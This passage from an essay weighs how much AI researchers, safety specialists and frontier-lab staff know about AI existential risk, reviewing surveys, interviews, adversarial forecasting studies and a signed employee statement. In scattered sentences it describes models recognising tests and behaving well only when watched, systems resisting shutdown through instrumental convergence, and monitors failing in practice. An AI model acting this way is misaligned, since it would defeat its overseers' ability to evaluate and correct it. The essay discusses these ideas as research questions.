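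The computer scientist Michael Littman took the argument further in a 2015 interview, saying that proposing specific safety mechanisms was like trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars" (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023, *AI Risk Skepticism*). Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers had already published a great deal, and that AI systems were already in use. Littman's comparison is now a poor reason to put off safety research, since researchers have capable systems to study. But it still supports his wider point that safety depends on the details of the machine, which AI researchers know best.

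Safety specialists may also have gaps in their knowledge. In Field's survey, they were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with certain standard machine-learning concepts, although only about ten specialists took part. If a question requires both kinds of knowledge, a specialist who lacks one is also judging outside their expertise.

### The case against

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on safety, argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts". They specialise in one branch of AI, such as computer vision, which does not make them experts in others, including safety. He compares them to software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity. Similarly, a person who knows everything about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits.

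The comparison with security is better because security requires a skill that developers often lack. Developers mostly want a program to work for people who use it as intended, while security experts look for ways somebody could deliberately make it fail. Excellent programmers leave holes in their software because their ordinary work doesn't train them to look for them. Similarly, an AI researcher who measures a model's average score may never ask whether the model behaves well only when it can tell that it is being tested.

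Defenders of AI researchers can reasonably reply that security experts earned their authority by breaking into real systems, and that anyone can check whether a break-in worked. Safety specialists can do something similar with today's models, so the comparison supports their judgement of those models, but it supports their opinions about extinction much less. Security experts can also usually program, whereas some well-known safety researchers do not write code. Yampolskiy answers that nobody needs to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of pandemics from biological weapons. That is true, but estimating how far a particular virus would spread requires knowing the biology.

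Yampolskiy is inconsistent about majorities. He dismisses the objection that most AI researchers are not worried by saying that people cannot vote on facts. Yet earlier in the same paper he cites open letters with thousands of signatures from leading practitioners to support his claim of a broad consensus about AI risk. He is more careful about bias. He accuses AI researchers of a conflict of interest, admits that he would himself benefit if safety research flourished, and suggests that juries of scientists from outside the field might judge the evidence. Such jurors would also be judging a question outside their expertise, but they would at least hear from both sides before answering.

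Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, worries instead that his colleagues rely too heavily on one way of thinking. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), he describes two approaches. People who take the "Engineering" approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or seem likely to get worse. People who take the "Philosophy" approach consider what extremely advanced systems would be like, often through thought experiments such as Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips. Both groups see badly chosen objectives as a problem, but only the second treats them as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Steinhardt puts the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%. If he is right, surveys of the field mostly record what the Engineering approach implies.

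Steinhardt argues in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that the Engineering approach is a poor guide to the future because AI systems change in kind as they grow. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to do new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them to do that. In another experiment, small networks learned to solve every mathematical problem in their training set within about 1,000 steps but failed almost completely on new problems. After a million steps, they solved nearly all of the new ones too. Steinhardt dates four such shifts to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that anyone who extrapolates trends should expect them to break more and more often. Four hand-picked events are weak evidence, and he concedes that the list probably favours recent ones.

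A commenter objected that all of this evidence came from Engineering, and asked whether Philosophy had ever made better predictions. Steinhardt did not name any, but replied that each approach has its strengths, and that researchers who now rely on 95% empirical evidence and 5% philosophy should move to a roughly even split. His own preference was 70 to 30. He also thinks the Philosophy camp underrates experiments, whose results often hold for later systems. His argument gives readers a reason to discount AI researchers' answers somewhat, but not to replace them with philosophers' answers.

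### Social scientists and the public

Knowing how models work, or how they might go wrong, helps little with the last two parts of the question. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents generally agreed that research on human subjects is valuable, but the technical researchers tended to value it less and worked with other disciplines less often. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

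Bo and colleagues give the example of tools that explain AI systems' decisions. Researchers built them assuming that explanations would help people use the systems well. When others tested such tools on real users, they found that explanations could lead people to trust a system too much and make worse decisions. The same could happen with tools for detecting bad goals. A monitor might work perfectly in the laboratory but fail in a company where tired staff approve whatever it lets through, and testing only models would not reveal this problem.

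*What Makes An Expert?* (2024) adds that when people with credentials in one field speak for another, they can push aside those who know the subject from experience but have no formal standing. It recommends that developers state what makes someone an expert and what that person is supposed to contribute. Anyone quoting a survey could likewise write "people who published at a machine-learning conference" instead of "experts".

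*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, more than any round of ESPAI. Only 3% named an existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI. This is compatible with ESPAI's results, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about false information. But researchers' assessments of the risks were surprisingly close to the public's, which is awkward for the survey argument. Technical knowledge may happen to support what the public already thinks, but one would also expect this result if Collins and Evans are right and researchers answer such questions as ordinary citizens.

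O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. Whether they should do so is partly a question of values, and AI researchers have no special authority on those. Collins and Evans distinguish the rights of people with a stake in a decision from the authority of people who know something about it. Everyone AI might kill has a claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable, but having a stake does not help them estimate the risk. Some members of the public have relevant expertise, as the sheep farmers did. For example, a nurse who uses a diagnostic system every day may know better than its designers when her colleagues stop checking its answers.

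### Some hard cases

A nuclear physicist can calculate what a warhead would do to a city. Whether the threat of using it will deter an enemy depends on what the enemy's leaders believe and fear, and the economist Thomas Schelling did some of the best-known work on this. But deterrence is also a hybrid question. If one side's missiles could destroy the other's in their silos, both sides have a reason to strike first, and it takes physics and engineering to work out whether the missiles could do that. Herman Kahn, who trained as a physicist, became a leading nuclear strategist by studying strategy for years. Much like a nuclear physicist who hasn't studied strategy, an AI researcher asked about extinction understands the technology but not necessarily the people who will use it.

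A vision researcher asked whether language models might deceive their users is closer to her own field. She knows that a network can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and that a tiny change to an image can make it mistake one object for another. Both show that good test results can hide a serious fault. But a vision model that makes such a mistake has no representation of the person testing it, whereas the worry about deception is that a model will recognise a test and behave differently because of it. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) warns that experts go wrong when two fields use the same words for things with different causes, as when a neuroscientist who studies learning in synapses makes claims about learning in organisations. The words "robustness" and "failure" could mislead a vision researcher in this way. Her opinion deserves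 more weight than a layperson's, and would deserve much more after a month's reading on the subject.

A philosopher with no training in machine learning can find a bad step in an argument. Bostrom's claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, for example, is largely conceptual, and a philosopher is well qualified to attack or defend it. Experiments are needed to find out which goals training produces. Ballantyne allows outsiders to make conditional claims, so the philosopher can properly say that if training produces systems that pursue long-term goals, those systems will probably have reason to avoid being switched off. To give a probability that AI will cause extinction, however, the philosopher has to rely on other people's evidence about whether training does produce such systems.

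Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they disagree sharply about the danger of AI. According to Field, LeCun thinks the risk is effectively zero, far below the other two men's estimates. A difference in their knowledge of machine learning cannot explain this disagreement. The disagreement also does not prove that the question lies outside their field, since experts often disagree about open questions within their own fields.

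Much of the disagreement is about the goals training will produce and whether people can correct them. LeCun has argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers need not build it into machines. Hinton thinks a system with almost any goal will find it useful to gain more control. Field's respondents divided along similar lines. Those who expected AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think people could always switch them off, while others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

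The three men should be most reliable on these parts of the question, so their disagreement suggests that the evidence from machine learning does not yet settle even these. A reader might give more weight to Bengio, who has since made safety his main work and led the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments. But safety specialists also disagree. Yampolskiy has worked on safety for longer than Bengio, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives his estimate as 99%.

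## How much AI researchers know about AI safety research

AI researchers who do no safety research could still learn its main arguments from a few weeks of reading. They could then answer ESPAI's questions much better than researchers who know the arguments only from headlines. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that most researchers have not done this reading. It is harder to tell whether doing so would change their answers.

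### Field's survey of eight concepts

The most direct evidence comes from Severin Field's survey, a project for a summer research fellowship in Cambridge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports the answers of the 111 who took part, a response rate of about 10%. Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The last column shows the share who chose one of the two lowest points, meaning they had at most heard the name.

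| Term | Meaning | Little or no familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which programs learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent many linked probabilities as a network | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
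| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

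Instrumental convergence matters most for the question of extinction. It is the idea that an intelligent agent, whatever its final goal, will probably do better if it stays in operation and acquires resources. A system trying to cure malaria and a system trying to win chess tournaments would both fail if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. Much of the case that AI could become dangerous without anyone intending harm depends on this idea. Yet 63% of respondents, and 70% of the academics among them, had never heard of it or knew only the name.

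Respondents who were less familiar with the term tended to agree more that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated" (the correlation was −0.23, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Among respondents who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

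Although 43% of respondents thought that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents held both views.

### Weaknesses of the survey

The abstract of Field's survey wrongly says that only 21% of respondents had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which is the survey's most quotable figure. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, and some of the remaining 63% may also have recognized the name.

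Researchers can also understand a problem without knowing the term for it. Most people who train models practise empirical risk minimisation every working day, yet 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with the phrase. The same may be true of instrumental convergence, because 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about the term. Some of them may have got the belief from films. The survey could also overstate understanding, since respondents rated their own familiarity, and a person can recognise a term without being able to explain the argument behind it. Researchers can assess the danger without knowing about coherent extrapolated volition, which is a proposal about what an AI should aim for.

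The link between unfamiliarity and low concern is weak (a correlation of −0.23), although Field describes it as strong. Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how overstated respondents thought the risks were. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4.

A handful of safety specialists may account for much of this correlation. Apparently only seven of them rated the survey's statements, because their average ratings are all exact sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, and 4.71 is 33/7). They averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics, and they knew the safety terms better than the other respondents. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, these seven people alone would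 produce a correlation of roughly −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference among the others. Most of the specialists came from Field's own fellowship, and people who join such a programme usually take the risks seriously already.

Field also tested whether reading about AI risk would change respondents' views. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth, which served as the control, was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention general intelligence or extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small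 to rule out chance.

Field takes this as a sign of entrenched worldviews, but it may only show that the experiment was small and the reading short. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. The texts took less than five minutes to read, and few professionals would change their minds after reading so little.

### How much ESPAI's respondents had thought about it

ESPAI did not test respondents' knowledge, but it asked how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines, which gives a rough idea. The subject was a particular interest for 10.3%, and about 30% more chose the next answer, "a lot", which AI Impacts defined for respondents as having thought enough to have their own views. Fewer than a quarter had thought about it only "a little" or "very little", which meant at most that it had come up in conversation a few times. If Field's respondents are at all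 typical, many researchers have formed a view on advanced AI without reading much of the research on its dangers.

Researchers who had thought more about the subject gave estimates of the risk that were at most modestly higher. On the questions about extinction or similar disempowerment, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% among those who had thought little and 9% among those who had thought a lot or a great deal. On the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, both groups gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5%. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, those who had thought least should have given much lower figures than the rest.

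One table in the same paper probably has two figures swapped. It shows 71% of those who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome over a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The 71% cannot be right, because the median answer in that group was 5%. The table also shows 41% of those who had thought more giving an extremely *good* outcome over a 10% chance. If the 41% belongs to the extremely bad outcome instead, the table fits both the median and the 38% that the paper reports for all respondents.

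AI Impacts points out that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which is good evidence that safety enthusiasts are not responsible for the headline result. But because these respondents gave the same median as everyone else, the figure may depend little on anything AI researchers know, which weakens the case for citing the survey as expert opinion.

ESPAI also gave some respondents a short summary of Russell's argument about systems that pursue their stated goals too literally. Most of them considered the problem important, and Grace and colleagues report that 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They also rated it more important and more difficult than respondents in 2016 had, but on the whole they did not think it more valuable to work on now. Unfamiliarity with the argument cannot explain this, because they had just read it. They may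 not have known the case for starting early, which a short summary has no room for, or they may have known it and disagreed.

### Gates's interviews

An interviewer can find out whether a researcher disagrees with an idea or doesn't know about it, which is hard to do with a questionnaire. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Gates found that 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

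In Field's later survey, 67% of respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples differ, but the term has probably spread since Gates's interviews, which took place before ChatGPT's release. If learning the term made researchers worry, their concern should have risen too, but in ESPAI the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell between 2022 and 2023.

Gates presented researchers with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Gates also described instrumental convergence in plain words, arguing that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both arguments, and their objections are more informative than the number on each side.

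Some objections suggest that the researcher had not come across the argument before. For example, safety researchers argue that almost any objective would make a system resist being shut off, so designers would have to take special steps to avoid this. Several researchers replied that designers would not give a system such an objective. Others objected that humans have misaligned goals too, or that alignment need not be perfect, and further reading might not change their minds. The objection that testing will catch any problems is harder to classify. Safety specialists answer that a capable system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, but someone who knows this can still think that developers will find a way round it.

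Five to six months later, 51% of the researchers told Gates that the interview had lastingly changed their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. An hour's conversation seems to have had far more effect than Field's five minutes of reading. However, Gates had no comparison group, the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them, and those whose beliefs changed may not have become more worried. Gates also asked 55 of them about working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more, find a specific research question or have some incentive.

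A short encounter with the arguments may also persuade people before they know enough to judge them. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, raised counterarguments in the discussion that followed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 audience members before and after. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

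Before the talk, audience members who knew more about the subject were no more worried than those who knew less, so Field's correlation did not appear in this group. The audience was unusual, since its median estimate was already around 50%, and there was no control group. The newcomers may have changed their views because they had learned something important, or because they could not yet think of a counterargument.

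### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gave people far more time with the arguments. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who had strongly opposing views on AI risk and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Of the eleven "sceptics", nine were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists in the risks under discussion. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on the danger of AI, and most of them questioned experts from Google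 DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the concerned group barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI rather than anything the sceptics had told them. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

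A person can know the arguments and still think the risk is tiny. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, two well-informed groups ended with estimates more than 150 times apart. In ESPAI, the median answer of people who had thought more was less than twice that of people who had thought less. The two surveys asked different questions: Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, while ESPAI also included permanent disempowerment. This difference cannot explain the gap between the two groups in the Rosenberg study, because they answered the same question.

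The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed more about what counts as evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, though they said demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would shift their views. The concerned group started from the example of the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Reading more safety research would not obviously settle which starting point is better.

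Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the sceptics were more worried than their figures suggest. Several considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe far too high. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

None of this shows how a typical AI researcher would react to 80 hours of reading. The organisers chose sceptics who had given low estimates in a 2022 tournament and defended them well, and such people are hard to persuade on any subject. Most of the sceptics were forecasters, not AI researchers. Opponents who work together also often converge only weakly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, found that about 34% reported some change in belief,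 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### Does ignorance explain low concern?

If researchers who know more about AI safety research are also more concerned, the knowledge may have caused the concern, as when a researcher learns about instrumental convergence and starts to worry. Or the concern may have come first, because people who are already worried look for research on the danger, while people who think it imaginary have little reason to. Grace and colleagues give this second possibility as a reason not to read too much into the higher estimates of people who had thought more about the issue.

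Something else may cause researchers both to read about AI safety and to worry about it. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to do either. This may be common, since 42% of Field's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, and Gates found that researchers who accepted the arguments for danger were also likely to expect such systems eventually. A taste for long abstract arguments or having worried friends could also lead researchers to do both. In the *Roots of Disagreement* study, one of the most informative things participants could learn was whether their own peers had changed their minds.

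All three are probably true to some extent. Gates's interviews are the best sign that information itself can change researchers' beliefs, and some of the objections Gates recorded seem to come from not knowing the argument. But ESPAI's respondents gave fairly similar answers however much they had thought about the subject, and the forecasters stayed unconvinced after weeks of study. Ignorance probably explains some of the low concern among AI researchers, but there is no good evidence that it explains most of it.

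An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations. Its participants would be a random sample of authors from the main conferences, paid enough that nearly all took part. The organisers would measure how worried each person was, when they expected human-level AI, and how well they understood the arguments. The questions on the arguments should have right answers. For example, participants could explain why a system might resist being switched off, then find the mistake in a faulty version of the argument. Half, chosen at random, would take a ten-hour course on the best arguments for and against AI being dangerous, and the rest would take an equally long course on an unrelated part of machine learning. Everyone would answer the same questions again six months later.

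If knowledge causes concern, the people who took the safety course should end up more worried than the others. If concern causes reading, the course should make little difference, but people who were worried at the start should have read more about safety in their own time, whichever course they took. If the date by which people expect human-level AI affects both their knowledge and their concern, the course should make little difference, and people who expect the same date should be about equally worried however much they know.

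If participants were more worried after the course, that would not prove their worry was justified, since a course in astrology might also increase belief in astrology. The organisers could therefore add two more groups, one that hears only the case for danger and one that hears only the case against. If each group moved towards the case it heard, the change in opinion would show only that the courses were persuasive.

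The experiment would have to be much larger than Field's. Answers to Field's statements had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. Each group would need about 16 × (1.2 ÷ 0.3)², or 256, people for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 points. Paying each person in the two main groups for ten hours would cost about $1 million at ESPAI's rate of $50 for 15 minutes.

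## Whether safety specialists and laboratory staff are better judges

If most AI researchers have never studied the dangers of AI, surveys could instead ask people who have. Safety specialists give much higher estimates of the risk than ESPAI's respondents do. But many of them took up the subject because they already thought AI was dangerous, so their estimates may reflect that earlier belief more than what they have since learned. Staff at the leading AI companies have seen models that nobody outside has, but they have money and reputations at stake.

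### What specialists say

In February 2026, the organisers of a private conference for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. ESPAI's respondents in 2023 gave a median of 5% for a similar outcome from AI within 100 years.

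Two earlier surveys also went to specialists. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* covered researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran the other in 2021, mostly among staff of similar organisations.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 researchers invited | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 10% | 23% |
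| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 people invited | A drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | About 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 conference attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

These figures do not form a trend, because the questions differed. Bensinger asked whether the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. As one respondent pointed out, that could describe a future far better than the present. The 2026 question did not name a cause, so nuclear war and pandemics counted too. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

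Specialists also disagree with each other at least as much as with everyone else. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95% in 2026, and from about 1% to about 99% in 2021. Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that too little technical safety research would ruin much of the future's value. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from roughly those organisations (58%) did, so even an insider overestimated how worried his colleagues were.

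### Why philosophers of religion believe in God

A selection effect is a pattern in a group's views that comes from who joined the group, not from what its members learned. Philosophy has a well-documented example. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports the PhilPapers survey of staff at 99 leading philosophy departments, which 931 of 1,972 people answered. Among those who specialised in the philosophy of religion, 72% were theists, compared with 12% of the others. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares these figures with those from two later surveys, which found similar gaps (73% against 24%, and about 60% against 15%).

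Someone who trusts specialists might conclude that the people who know the arguments for God best find them convincing. Most atheists would probably reply that believers are more likely to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat a view's popularity among philosophers as evidence that it is true. They note that agreement among scientists is often strong evidence, but that philosophers arguably converge less over time than scientists do.

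De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and how their beliefs had changed. Religious identity or upbringing was a reason for 44% of them, though only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their views. Seventeen had gone from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates who had just learned the objections to theism, and 13 had gone the other way. These changes left four fewer theists overall, yet 61% of the respondents were theists, so most of those theists must have believed before they studied the arguments.

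These are people's own accounts of their past, and they leave out anyone who lost their faith and then left the field. But including those people would only strengthen the conclusion that studying the field did not create its theist majority. De Cruz also cites experiments in which theists rated arguments for God's existence more highly than atheists did. People who join a field with a belief may judge its evidence in a way that protects that belief.

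### How strong selection could be in AI safety

Suppose that 1,000 people start careers in AI, and 20% of them already believe that the risk of catastrophe is high. Suppose also that believers are ten times as likely as the others to go into safety, at rates of 10% and 1%. Then 20 of the 200 believers become specialists, along with 8 of the 800 others. Of these 28 specialists, 20 believe that the risk is high, which is 71%, and none of them has learned anything yet. The general rule is

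odds of belief among specialists = odds among newcomers × how many times likelier believers are to enter.

Here the odds among newcomers are 1 to 4, and multiplying by ten gives 10 to 4, or 71%. In this example, a reader learns nothing from a survey of specialists that they could not have learned from a survey of newcomers.

The philosophers' figures imply a factor on the order of ten. If selection explains the whole gap in theism, believers were about 20 times as likely as nonbelievers to enter the philosophy of religion by Bourget and Chalmers's figures, and about nine times as likely by those of the later surveys.

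In AI safety, a smaller factor would be enough. In ESPAI, 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome within 100 years. At least three quarters of the leaders surveyed in 2026 gave 14% or more. If 80% of them gave at least 10%, the higher share than in ESPAI could be explained by people with that level of concern being about six times as likely as others to end up in the survey. The organisers' choice of guests would account for part of that factor. People inside the field complained that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion, and researchers who care mainly about AI's present harms would be unlikely to attend a conference on existential risk.

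This calculation shows that selection could explain the whole gap, but learning could also explain some of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with safety concepts.

### Why selection does not make specialists wrong

People enter most fields because they think the work is important. Most oncologists believed cancer was harmful before they entered the field, and people don't trust them less for it. When someone changes career because they have read the arguments about AI and found them sound, their judgement has some value. It would be lazy to dismiss safety specialists because they were worried before they joined, or to defer to them just because they work on safety.

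The comparison with oncology is limited. Oncologists see which patients die, so one who began with exaggerated fears will eventually find out, but nobody who studies extinction from AI gets that kind of correction. Surveys of specialists also leave out people who read the same arguments, found them weak and went to work on something else. Those people may have understood the arguments just as well, but nobody has a list from which to survey them.

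To separate selection from learning, researchers could ask everyone who starts a doctorate in machine learning or a safety fellowship how likely they think catastrophe is, and ask again every year, including those who leave. If people who go into safety are as worried on their first day as they are five years later, selection explains their views. If their level of worry changes, something that happened after they joined must be responsible.

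Comparing today's newcomers with today's veterans would be easier but could mislead. Someone who joined in 2014, when many people thought the subject eccentric, probably differs in many ways from someone who joined in 2025. The veterans also include only people who stayed, and those who stopped believing in the danger had a good reason to leave.

Even if people's views really change after they join, learning might not be the reason. De Cruz cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most at Harvard rejected. Presumably both groups had studied the matter, and each had picked up the view of the people around them. To test for this in AI safety, researchers could compare people who trained among worried colleagues with people who studied the same material elsewhere. Fellowships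 could help by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery, so that the accepted and rejected groups would start with similar views.

The PhilPapers survey of philosophers ran in 2009 and again in 2020. Among people who took part both times, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. This is a net change, so individuals may have moved in opposite directions, but it suggests that philosophers rarely change their minds once they have jobs. If safety specialists are similar, their views mostly depend on what they thought when they joined the field.

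### Laboratory staff and academics

Staff at the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can use those models before anyone else. They know which experiments failed and how fast the next model is improving. An academic may not learn this until months later, if at all.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones, until progress no longer depends on people. Twenty participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility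 that AI could improve itself in this way.

The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the laboratory researchers. Laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path from existing systems to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes the whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

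Participants explained the divide in several ways. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside had watched one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where a person who talks about intelligence explosions risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some laboratory staff said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which is the selection effect again. Sceptics said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

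All of these explanations are plausible, and the interviews cannot show how much each contributes. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of whom were found through recommendations or contacts from a safety training programme. The groups' views also overlapped. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one laboratory researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

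Events since then have favoured the laboratory staff on at least the first step. Conitzer, an academic computer scientist, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that AI already seems to speed up the creation of new models considerably, with people still doing some of the work. He finds less direct evidence that an AI system could design a much more capable successor on its own. He asked a publicly available AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so without further help, and then improved the model when he asked. The result was still poor, but he could not know what a company would get from the same request using its own computing power and its best unreleased model.

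In the interviews, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems that are best at AI research for their own use. That could soon leave outsiders even less informed than insiders, and make insiders' claims harder to check. But insiders' advantage is mostly in judging how capable AI will become, and access to an unreleased model does not help anyone predict whether governments will cooperate to control it.

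### What a signature shows

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

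A signed statement has some advantages over an anonymous survey. Readers can look up many of the signatories and see what they work on, rather than guess how many are qualified. Signatories also put their reputations behind a claim that colleagues and current or future employers can read, while survey respondents can enter a number and give it no further thought. Non-response cannot undermine the basic finding that at least 1,171 insiders were willing to say this in public.

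But a statement includes only the people who agreed to it. The signatures would represent 23% of a workforce of 5,000 or 6% of one of 20,000, and even the right percentage would not show whether the other employees disagreed, were afraid to sign or never saw the statement. A survey records sceptics' answers too. It can also ask for probabilities, whereas people who put the risk at 1% and at 90% could both sign this statement.

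Signatories gave different reasons for supporting the same request. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. He did not say in his comment how likely disaster is.

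Signing may also be less risky than it seems. An Anthropic employee who signs publicly agrees with the chief executive, and one who refuses may feel more exposed. An anonymous survey removes that pressure. Signers also are not asking any company to give up its lead, since the request concerns pacing the whole frontier at once. The statement is good evidence that many insiders, including very senior ones, take loss of control seriously, but poor evidence of what the typical employee believes.

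### Interests on both sides

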